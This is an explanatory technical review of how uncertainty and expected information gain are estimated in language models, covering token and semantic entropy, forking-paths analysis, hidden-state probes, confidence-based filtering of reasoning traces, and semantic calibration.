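# Estimating uncertainty and expected information gain from the internal states of language models

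## What is being estimated, and from which signals?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write, a program draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Uncertainty estimation means trying to work out from this process how far to trust the output. A model with no reliable information about a drug will often produce a fluent answer anyway, and a good estimate could serve as a warning to the reader. It could also help decide whether to answer now, run a search or ask the user a question.

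Researchers base their estimates on either a model's output or its activations. The output provides the probabilities the model assigns and the variety among its answers when it is asked the same question several times. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to those probabilities. Reading them requires access to the model's inner workings, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. How well the findings apply to the strongest commercial systems is mostly guesswork.

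### From text to a random draw

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, word pieces that are often three or four characters long. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The network looks up each token's vector and adds information about the token's position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feedforward network transforms each vector on its own. Both add their results to the existing vector. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes this standard design, in which the vector at any point is a running sum of all the contributions so far. A mask prevents information from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones.

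A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 80,000 hidden states, and anyone who wants to read uncertainty from activations has to choose among them. The choice matters because, according to *Transformers*, a chapter of a standard textbook on language processing, the vectors in early layers represent the current token, while those in the highest layers usually represent the next token.

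The next token comes directly from just one of these vectors, the final layer's hidden state at the last position. The network multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

The temperature, τ, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The table shows the resulting probabilities at four temperatures. Its last column adds each row's entropy, a measure of spread that the next part defines.

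| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between logits, so sampling almost always picks the top token, while a high temperature narrows them. The hidden state and the logits are identical in all four rows, yet the entropy varies sevenfold. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) treat a change of temperature as a change of language model. Even without adopting that view, entropy figures from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same temperature.

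Sampling the next token is the only random step in generation. The same preceding text gives the same hidden states and probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The network processes a sampled token like any other text, so an unlucky sample early in an answer can commit the rest of the answer to it.

### Entropy and surprise

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token:

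H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with the base-2 logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when a single token has all the probability. For four tokens, it peaks at ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely. The textbook example at temperature 1 has an entropy of 1.21 nats, fairly close to that maximum.

The surprise of the token that then appears is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it, −ln p. In the example, the surprise is 0.82 nats if "all" comes next and 2.53 nats if "that" does. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is now" as an example of high surprise. It adds that the term is meant only in its information-theoretic sense and does not imply that the model feels anything.

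People often confuse entropy with surprise. As *ARES* (2025) points out, entropy is a property of the distribution and does not depend on which token is sampled. It is therefore defined before sampling, while surprise is defined only once a token has been drawn. Entropy equals the average surprise over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When a model generates text at temperature 1, the surprise of its tokens therefore averages out to its entropy. On text from another source, the average surprise can be far higher than the entropy.

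Both quantities can also be computed for text that the model did not write. A single run over a finished text yields the distribution at every position, whereas generation needs a separate run for each token (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Comparing on-policy text, which the model itself generated, with text from elsewhere therefore takes little compute. G. and Lindsey (2026) made this comparison for the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. The median token entropy on the model's own chat replies was 0.02 nats, roughly what results when one token has 99.7 per cent of the probability and a single rival has the rest. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among five or six tokens. The two kinds of text also differ in format, so authorship alone does not account for the gap. Still, most of what a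 chat model writes involves almost no randomness, so any useful information in token entropy must come from a small minority of positions.

*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy in written reasoning tends to be low where the model completes a stock phrase or does a simple calculation, and high where several continuations are viable. The paper argues against the common shortcut of averaging token entropy over a whole answer. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*, from the widely available LM-Polygraph library, implements this average as a score for the answer. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer each have an entropy of 0.02 nats and the tenth, the name that matters, has 1.10. The mean is 0.13 nats, the same as for an answer with mild uncertainty about phrasing throughout.

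### Words, answers and meanings

Herbold and Lemmerich describe generation as a tree. The root is an empty text, and each branch adds a possible next token with its probability. The same tree contains the prompt, the answer and a reader's interpretation of the answer. Fixing the prompt and leaving out the interpretation gives a smaller tree that starts where the prompt ends, and each path from there to a leaf is a complete answer. This smaller tree has three kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty over the next token applies at a single fork, uncertainty over whole answers as exact strings applies across all the leaves, and uncertainty over meanings applies across groups of leaves whose answers mean the same thing.

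Entropy over strings and entropy over tokens can both fail to distinguish a model that has a settled answer from one that is close to guessing. Asked "What is the capital of France?", one model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", each with probability one third, while another answers "Paris", "Rome" or "Lyon" with the same probabilities. Both models have an entropy over strings of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Their token entropies also match, at 1.10 nats for the first token, where the answers diverge, and zero afterwards. Only the entropy over meanings differs, at zero for the first model and 1.10 nats for the second.

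In general, entropy over strings equals entropy over meanings plus the average entropy over phrasings within a meaning. The first model's 1.10 nats come entirely from phrasing, while the second's come entirely from meaning. The phrasing term is noise when the goal is to judge whether to trust an answer.

Semantic entropy is the meaning term by itself. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gave the measure its standard form, building on a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues. The computation has three steps.

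1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. A second language model judges whether answer A implies answer B and B implies A, given the question. If both hold, the two go in one group.
3. Add up the probability of each group c and take the entropy over groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If those are unavailable, the share of samples with the same meaning provides an estimate of that meaning's probability. For example, if seven of ten samples mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats.

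Ten samples give a coarse estimate, because a meaning with a true probability of 5 per cent will be missing from about 60 per cent of such sets. The grouping step also makes mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others the exact date, 1 October 1998. The procedure put them in separate groups, which caused a false alarm.

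A more basic limit is that semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed. But a model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer in every sample, so its semantic entropy will be zero.

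### How to score an uncertainty estimate

To test a measure like this, researchers collect questions with known answers, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got higher uncertainty scores. The usual summary is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

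Say two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, which covered 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over strings, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 0.691. The tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are old models by now, but the comparison isolates the effect of grouping by meaning, a fair improvement of about 0.10.

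AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time.

### Task states

We use the term "task state" for facts about a model's situation that are more abstract than individual words, such as whether it has a settled answer. Three cases show the range of these facts.

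The first is whether the model knows the answer to a question. "Knows" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. In an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024), a model that knows the capital of France answers Paris on every sample, while one that doesn't may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin.

Another quantity to estimate is whether a model's final answer will be correct, before it has finished reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tries to predict this on mathematics problems, using hidden states from partway through the model's written reasoning.

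A third thing to estimate is what the model is about to write. G. and Lindsey gave models prompts that left the topic open. Models that had been through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had largely settled on a topic before the first token of the reply. When the researchers supplied an opening on a different topic, output entropy rose.

Researchers can establish the true value of all three independently of the estimate, by marking the answer, waiting for the solution to finish, or sampling many replies and sorting them by topic. They need this value to test the estimate.

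### Uncertainty that information can remove

High entropy, even over meanings, is not by itself a reason to search. A model might spread its answers evenly over three cities both when asked for the capital of a country that rarely appears in its training data and when asked to name any European city. Looking up the capital would remove the first spread, but a search would not reduce the second, because any European city is a correct answer.

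The standard distinction is between epistemic uncertainty, which further information could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much one learned about the underlying facts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, conclude that the division depends on which observations are available. They use the example of a coin toss. Most people would call its uncertainty aleatoric, but someone with a full physical description of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so for that person much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

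A 2024 method by Hou and colleagues measures how much clarifying an ambiguous request would narrow down a model's answers. Hou and colleagues classed this quantity as aleatoric because the ambiguity lies in the data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues seem right to object, since asking the user a question would remove the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to measure separately. Farquhar and colleagues make no distinction between them in their analysis, and Herbold and Lemmerich deliberately drop it because they consider it often unclear and irrelevant to many applications. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) found a workable way to approximate it at the token level by comparing a model with a much larger one. If the larger model is confident about the next token and the smaller one is not, the smaller one presumably lacks knowledge.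 If both are unsure, the text itself is presumably unpredictable, though the larger model may lack the knowledge too.

Expected information gain is the relevant quantity for deciding whether to search or to ask. It is the average amount by which an observation should reduce uncertainty about something, computed before the observation is made.

### The two claims

Work on these questions leans on two claims, which are easy to run together and can fail separately.

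One is that low-level variability carries information about task state, so that when the next-token distribution spreads out, something has changed in the model's knowledge, plans or interpretation. Engineers have built on this idea for some time. In 2024, xjdr-alt released *entropix*, an experimental program that uses entropy to adapt how it samples tokens, with the aim of improving reasoning. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) spends more computation on exploring alternatives where the model is more uncertain. *ARES* treats high token entropy during training as a sign of "reasoning hesitation". As the Paris example shows, uncertainty about phrasing also raises token entropy, so all of these methods could mistake it for uncertainty about the task. *SEMIE* (2026) addresses this problem by branching over meanings instead of tokens, which avoids wasting computation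 on paraphrases.

The other claim is that hidden states carry more information than the output shows. They must carry at least as much, since the network computes its output from them. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tests a more substantive version of the claim. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score computed from the model's internals ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score computed from its token probabilities. The paper reports such an advantage in all three models tested, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent.

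Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, got mostly the opposite result. They tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks, using a simple readout of hidden states fitted on 50 labelled questions. It did worse than the best output-based score in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it did better for 11 of the 12 models. Which method does better therefore depends at least on the kind of question, and probably also on how good the output-based score is.

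## Does randomness at the level of words track how a task is going?

If the spread of the next-token distribution reflects how a task is going, a program could monitor it and intervene when the model has trouble. Entropix, an experimental sampler by xjdr-alt, is based on this idea. At every token, it computes two numbers from the distribution and chooses how to sample based on whether each is high or low.

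### Entropix and feedback control

One number is token entropy, the average surprise. The other is varentropy, the variance of surprise around that average:

V = Σ pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H)²

Varentropy is zero when all the candidates are equally likely, and large when some are far more surprising than others. It can distinguish between distributions with similar entropies. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a varentropy of zero. If one token has 90 per cent of the probability and a hundred others share the rest equally, the entropy is a little higher, at 0.79 nats, but the varentropy is 4.2.

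| Entropy | Varentropy | Typical distribution | What Entropix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | One token has almost all the probability | Takes the top token |
| High | Low | Many tokens are about equally likely | Inserts a token meant to prompt a clarifying question or more thought; if it has just done so, samples at a higher temperature |
| Low | High | One favourite and a long tail of unlikely tokens | Samples at an adjusted temperature from a wider set of candidates |
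| High | High | A few favourites and a broad tail | Samples at a high temperature, after cutting off more of the tail |

The developer set the thresholds for "high" and "low" by hand. Inserting a clarifying question when entropy is high and varentropy is low has the clearest rationale, because a flat distribution suggests that the model doesn't favor any option. But a request to name any European city also produces a fairly flat distribution, even though it needs no clarification.

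Entropix was released as code, without a controlled benchmark comparison against ordinary sampling or a test of whether the four combinations correspond to different situations in a task.

An independent developer later replaced the fixed rules with a feedback controller, which compares the current entropy with a target and adjusts the sampling settings to close the gap. The developer tested the approach with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Ordinary sampling solved 120 problems and the best controller solved 127, which the developer reported as a gain of 3 per cent from an untuned system.

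That controller was the best of nine variants, seven of which did worse than ordinary sampling. With 200 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is as large as the gain, so the result is very weak evidence that the controller helps. All six variants that adjusted temperature did worse than ordinary sampling. Temperature changes entropy directly, so those controllers were partly reacting to their own adjustments.

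### Tokens that change the answer

Forking Paths Analysis tests more directly whether the choice of a single token matters to the task. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 in five steps.

1. Generate one answer by always taking the most probable token. At each position, record the other likely tokens and their probabilities.
2. At each position, put in each token that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, and let the model finish the answer 30 times.
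3. Extract the final answer from every completion, using a second language model.
4. Combine the results into an outcome distribution for each position t. The probability of final answer a is Pₜ(a) = Σ pₜ(w) P(a | w), where pₜ(w) is the probability of token w at that position and P(a | w) is the estimated chance of ending at a after w.
5. Search the sequence of outcome distributions for sudden shifts, using a statistical model that weighs "no shift" against "at least one".

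For one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, completions most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At that token the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from then on almost every completion ended with her. The model's confidence in its final answer rose from about 40 per cent at the first token to nearly 100 per cent at the last, so an estimate taken only at the end would have missed the uncertainty.

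The share of answers with at least one sudden shift varied widely among the seven tasks. It was zero for tracking a coin through a series of flips, 27 per cent for grade-school arithmetic, 43 per cent for multiple-choice exam questions and 63 per cent for joining the last letters of names. Some shifts came at unexpected places. In one arithmetic problem, the probable final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

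Thirty completions, however, give only a rough estimate. If an outcome's true probability is one half, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the curve will fluctuate even when the true probability stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 completions per branch, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of completions, as it should if sampling noise caused it. The smoother curves were flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp jumps. Some of the behaviour that the 2024 paper described as rather chaotic in GPT-3.5 was probably noise, although the models differ.

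This pattern also reduces the number of completions the analysis needs. *Forking Fast* locates the jumps, then pools the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 completions at every fourth token, pooling helped about as much as drawing 3.3 times as many completions. It didn't help at the largest jumps, where neighbouring positions differ. Resampling at intervals of 32 tokens or more effectively missed the jumps.

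Token entropy limits how much a position can matter. Write A for the final answer and W for the next token. Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, the drop in entropy over final answers cannot exceed the entropy of the token:

H(A) − Σ p(w) H(A | w) ≤ H(W)

Sampling a token with an entropy of 0.02 nats therefore removes almost no uncertainty about the answer on average. Sampling one with an entropy of 1.10 nats could remove a lot or, as with the three phrasings of "Paris", none. Most positions can be ruled out as forks because their entropy is low, but high entropy alone doesn't show that a position is a fork.

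### Predicting and steering the outcome

The original analysis uses about a million tokens per answer, so it would be useful to read the outcome distribution from a hidden state instead. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* with Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained a linear probe on ten algebra questions. A linear probe is a simple predictor fitted to a model's hidden states without changing the model. They scored the probe by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the true one.

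The best probe scored 0.11 (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for always betting everything on the most common outcome. The reasoning so far may reveal the likely answer to any competent reader, so the researchers fed the same text to another model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its hidden states. That probe scored 0.19, achieving about nine tenths of the best probe's improvement over the 0.85 baseline.

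The remaining advantage could come from information about Llama's own tendencies that the text does not reveal, or from Gemma being smaller and worse at interpreting the text. The held-out test positions also seem to come from the same answers as the training positions. Since the outcome distribution barely changes between forks, a probe could do well just by identifying which part of an answer a position comes from.

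Zur and colleagues also tested when steering works. Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push its output towards a chosen result. To build a vector for one answer, they averaged the hidden states across 500 generations that ended in that answer, then subtracted the average across 500 generations that ended in a different one. They added the vector from a chosen position onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much more often the target answer came up than without steering.

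In the paper's main example, a question about profit on a book, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss". After that it almost never worked. Across token positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the target answer's probability without steering. The average correlation over four examples was 0.64.

Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The data fit this, but steering success was correlated with the probability of the target answer, and a model can be very unsure while giving a particular answer almost no chance. Once "loss" is in the text, a continuation ending in "profit" also has to contradict the earlier text. The four examples all used questions on which the model was known to be unsure, so they cannot show how well steering works when the model is confident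 from the start.

### High-entropy tokens in reasoning

The idea that entropy marks decisions has had the most influence in work on written reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Average entropy was highest for words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions, and lowest for word endings and fragments of formulas.

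The researchers then set a separate temperature for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Lowering it hurt accuracy more than lowering the temperature for the other tokens. Raising it did much less damage than raising the temperature for the other tokens, which could turn the output into nonsense. Randomness therefore appears to be more useful, or at least safer, at high-entropy positions.

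Wang and colleagues' best-known result concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. They applied the updates only to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model and raised the AIME 2025 score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 11 points. Training only on the other 80 per cent markedly reduced performance.

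This is at least partly because, when a token has almost no entropy, nearly every attempt contains the same token, so training can't learn from comparing successes and failures at that point. The result shows where training can have an effect, but not whether entropy reveals that a solution is going wrong.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds a link between entropy and a task's outcome, but only among high-entropy tokens, which make up about a quarter of all tokens. Among these, tokens from failed attempts are consistently more common than tokens from successful ones. At low entropy, the two distributions are almost identical.

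Averaging entropy over a whole trace (one complete piece of written reasoning) blurs this signal. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the average mostly reflected the proportion of transition words in the trace.

Harmless differences in phrasing can raise entropy here too. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability at a position. The paper uses entropy only to find candidate tokens, then swaps each one and examines the effect on the continuations, much as Forking Paths Analysis does.

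Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, worked out how much of the entropy concerns connecting words and formatting. They divide the vocabulary into these "scaffold" tokens and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(s) + s × H(scaffold) + (1 − s) × H(content)

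H(s) is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next. The other terms are the uncertainty within each kind, weighted by its probability. Suppose the next token has a one-half probability of being a scaffold token, the four possible connectives are equally likely, and the content has an entropy of only 0.08 nats. The total entropy is 1.43 nats. A position in the middle of a calculation, with no chance of a connective and a content entropy of 1.34 nats, would have a lower total, even though its uncertainty about content is more than 16 times as large.

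The scaffold part accounted for 19 to 24 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, and 26 to 41 per cent in models trained on mathematics or taught to imitate a stronger reasoning model. So the problem is larger in the kind of model where people most often use entropy to find decisions.

Connectives still matter, because "alternatively" can lead to a different method from "therefore". In one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. That is a substantial effect on the next step, but it does not show that connectives affect the final answer.

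### Filtering reasoning by confidence

One common way to improve accuracy is to sample many traces for a problem and take a majority vote on the answer. If token-level uncertainty tracks the quality of reasoning, a vote restricted to confident traces should do better. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method called DeepConf on this idea. It measures confidence at each position from the k most probable tokens:

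C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

Although C averages surprises, a higher value means more confidence, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others become very surprising and raise the average. With four equally likely tokens, C is 1.39. For the textbook distribution over "all", "the", "your" and "that", it is 1.59 at temperature 1 and about 2.1 at temperature 0.5.

DeepConf averages this value over long windows, typically of 2,048 tokens, so that a stretch of low confidence can stand out. It then scores a trace by its least confident windows or by its final stretch. Fu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem, kept the most confident tenth, and weighted each trace's vote by its confidence. When they scored traces by the final stretch, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT, another mathematics competition, rose from 69.6 to 83.9 per cent.

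For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the same setting raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one problem out of 30, but lowered it on HMMT from 92.9 to 88.9 per cent. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning, which they call a key limitation. A version that stops weak traces early saved up to 84.7 per cent of the tokens.

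Later tests have been less favourable. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question and found that DeepConf-style filters barely changed the majority vote, except when they kept only a tenth of the traces. Heavy filtering gave weaker results, which the paper attributes to having fewer traces left to vote.

A more serious objection is that confidence may be a proxy for the length of the reasoning trace. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC figures below compare right and wrong traces for the same problem.

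| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with length accounted for | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The confidence score was no better than guessing on either MATH500 (competition math problems) or GSM8K (grade-school math problems) once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict.

The reason is largely statistical. Confidence drifts slowly over hundreds of tokens, and a longer trace gives it more chances to drift down, so confidence in the lowest window tends to be lower even if nothing has gone wrong. Mallappa checked this within single traces by extending the portion examined from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which destroys the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

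The score may still reflect difficulty, since length may itself be a sign of it, but for this model the score is redundant because counting tokens is easier. Fu and colleagues compared their method mainly with majority voting, which ignores length. Their models were much larger and their problems harder, so some of their gains may still come from confidence, but confirming this would require a comparison with choosing the shortest traces.

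Other summaries of the same token probabilities might be more predictive. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least probable tenth of a trace's tokens, on the grounds that most of the others are generic. An average over a fixed share does not automatically fall as a trace gets longer. However, Mallappa found that average confidence over the whole trace also stopped being predictive once length was accounted for. The only feature that remained slightly predictive was rapid fluctuation between neighbouring tokens, which was slightly greater in wrong traces, but the difference was too small to improve the vote.

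### Doubt in words

Reasoning models also write sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) call this epistemic verbalization in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. It puts uncertainty about the reasoning into the text, where later steps can respond to it.

Expressions of doubt do affect the outcome. Kim and colleagues took failed reasoning traces from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points and let the models continue. When a short expression of doubt was added, with no hint about what was wrong, the models reached the right answer in about 15 per cent of cases. They did worse without one, and almost never succeeded when the cut came 90 per cent of the way through.

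Removing expressions of doubt can make reasoning models perform worse. Blocking nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", lowered the performance of two such models by around 10 per cent. The researchers also trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told to express no doubt. This training lowered a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent.

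Spontaneous doubt is a poor warning of error, though. When four reasoning models questioned a step without any visible error, the reasoning was wrong only 24.4 per cent of the time on average, according to GPT-5 as judge. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reasoning was wrong in general. If a quarter of all traces had gone wrong by that point, the doubts would carry no information. They could still help, because checking a correct step usually takes only a few tokens and checking a wrong one can lead to a correct answer.

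Kim and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty cannot influence later text until the model puts it into words, because generation depends only on the tokens so far. They overlook attention, which lets later positions draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. An estimate of uncertainty in those states could shape the rest of the answer without appearing in the text. They also prove that occasional doubts are enough to remove uncertainty about the answer, but they assume that each doubt removes at least a fixed amount of uncertainty while much remains, which is most of what they set out to prove.

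d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy partway through a trace, which often follow words like "wait". GPT-4o labelled more than a million traces and found such changes in 6.3 per cent. On mathematics, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in 14.4 per cent of the traces with a change and 32.7 per cent of those without. Hard problems probably account for much of this gap, since comparing traces for the same problem reduced it to about 8 points.

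Their data also show that these changes are only loosely tied to token entropy. A one-standard-deviation increase in a trace's average entropy was associated with about twice the odds of a change of strategy in crosswords, but little more than half the odds in mathematics. If the changes simply reflected token-level uncertainty, the association should have the same direction in both.

Entropy was more useful for deciding when to prompt a second attempt. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the model to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, and the gains were larger when the first attempt had high entropy. Changes of strategy that the model made unprompted brought no reliable benefit, even when entropy was high.

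### Errors with no variation

Like semantic entropy, all these methods can miss an error that the model makes every time. Measuring how common such errors are requires running the same prompt repeatedly and checking whether the answers that never change are correct.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, did this with 130 prompts and four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic (520 prompt-model pairs). They ran each prompt five times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer. They measured answer instability, the entropy over the five final answers, which harmless changes in the wording of the reasoning do not affect.

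| Five answers | Pairs | Majority answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error. Declining to answer in those cases would leave 81 per cent of the pairs answered and raise accuracy from about 81 to 90.5 per cent. But 40 of the 101 errors occurred despite perfect agreement.

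Some of those 40 would probably vary with more runs. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, five runs will all give that answer in 59 per cent of cases. Sampling more often would expose errors of this kind, though it would take more compute, but it would not expose a misconception that the model repeats every time.

The proportion also depends on the task. Agreement among runs predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on arithmetic, against 0.963 on prompts with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure overstates how well the method works, because only for those prompts did Arana and colleagues measure agreement by comparing whether each output met the constraint, which was also their test of correctness.

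## Why would training on tokens produce uncertainty about meanings?

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model by adjusting the model to give high probability to the next token in a huge body of text. The training objective has no term for meaning or confidence, so it isn't obvious why the spread of a model's answers over meanings should indicate its chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and test it on base models and on models with further training.

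### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues start by sorting answers into classes by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class. A model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence c:

P(top class is correct | semantic confidence = c) = c

In the experiments, the researchers estimated semantic confidence from 50 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1.

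The definition of calibration covers only the most probable class. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibration of every class's probability is too strong a property to hold in general. Semantic entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes, so the theory supports it only indirectly. Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so a calibrated model can still be badly wrong about some of them.

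### From token loss to calibrated answers

Pretraining minimises log loss, the average surprise of the tokens that actually come next. If a model is miscalibrated, its log loss could be lower. For example, a model might have 70 per cent confidence in its answers to a set of questions but be right only 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the model's most probable answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers its confidence to 60 per cent and cuts the loss by 0.023 nats per answer. This works because the surprise of an answer is the surprise of its meaning plus the surprise of its phrasing given that meaning, and the adjustment changes only the surprise of the meaning.

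Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, would reduce its loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement the network can easily learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising loss over slightly larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from those adjustments. Real training only approaches that minimum, but the assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. It also helps that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point to gain accuracy, which can leave the classifier overconfident.

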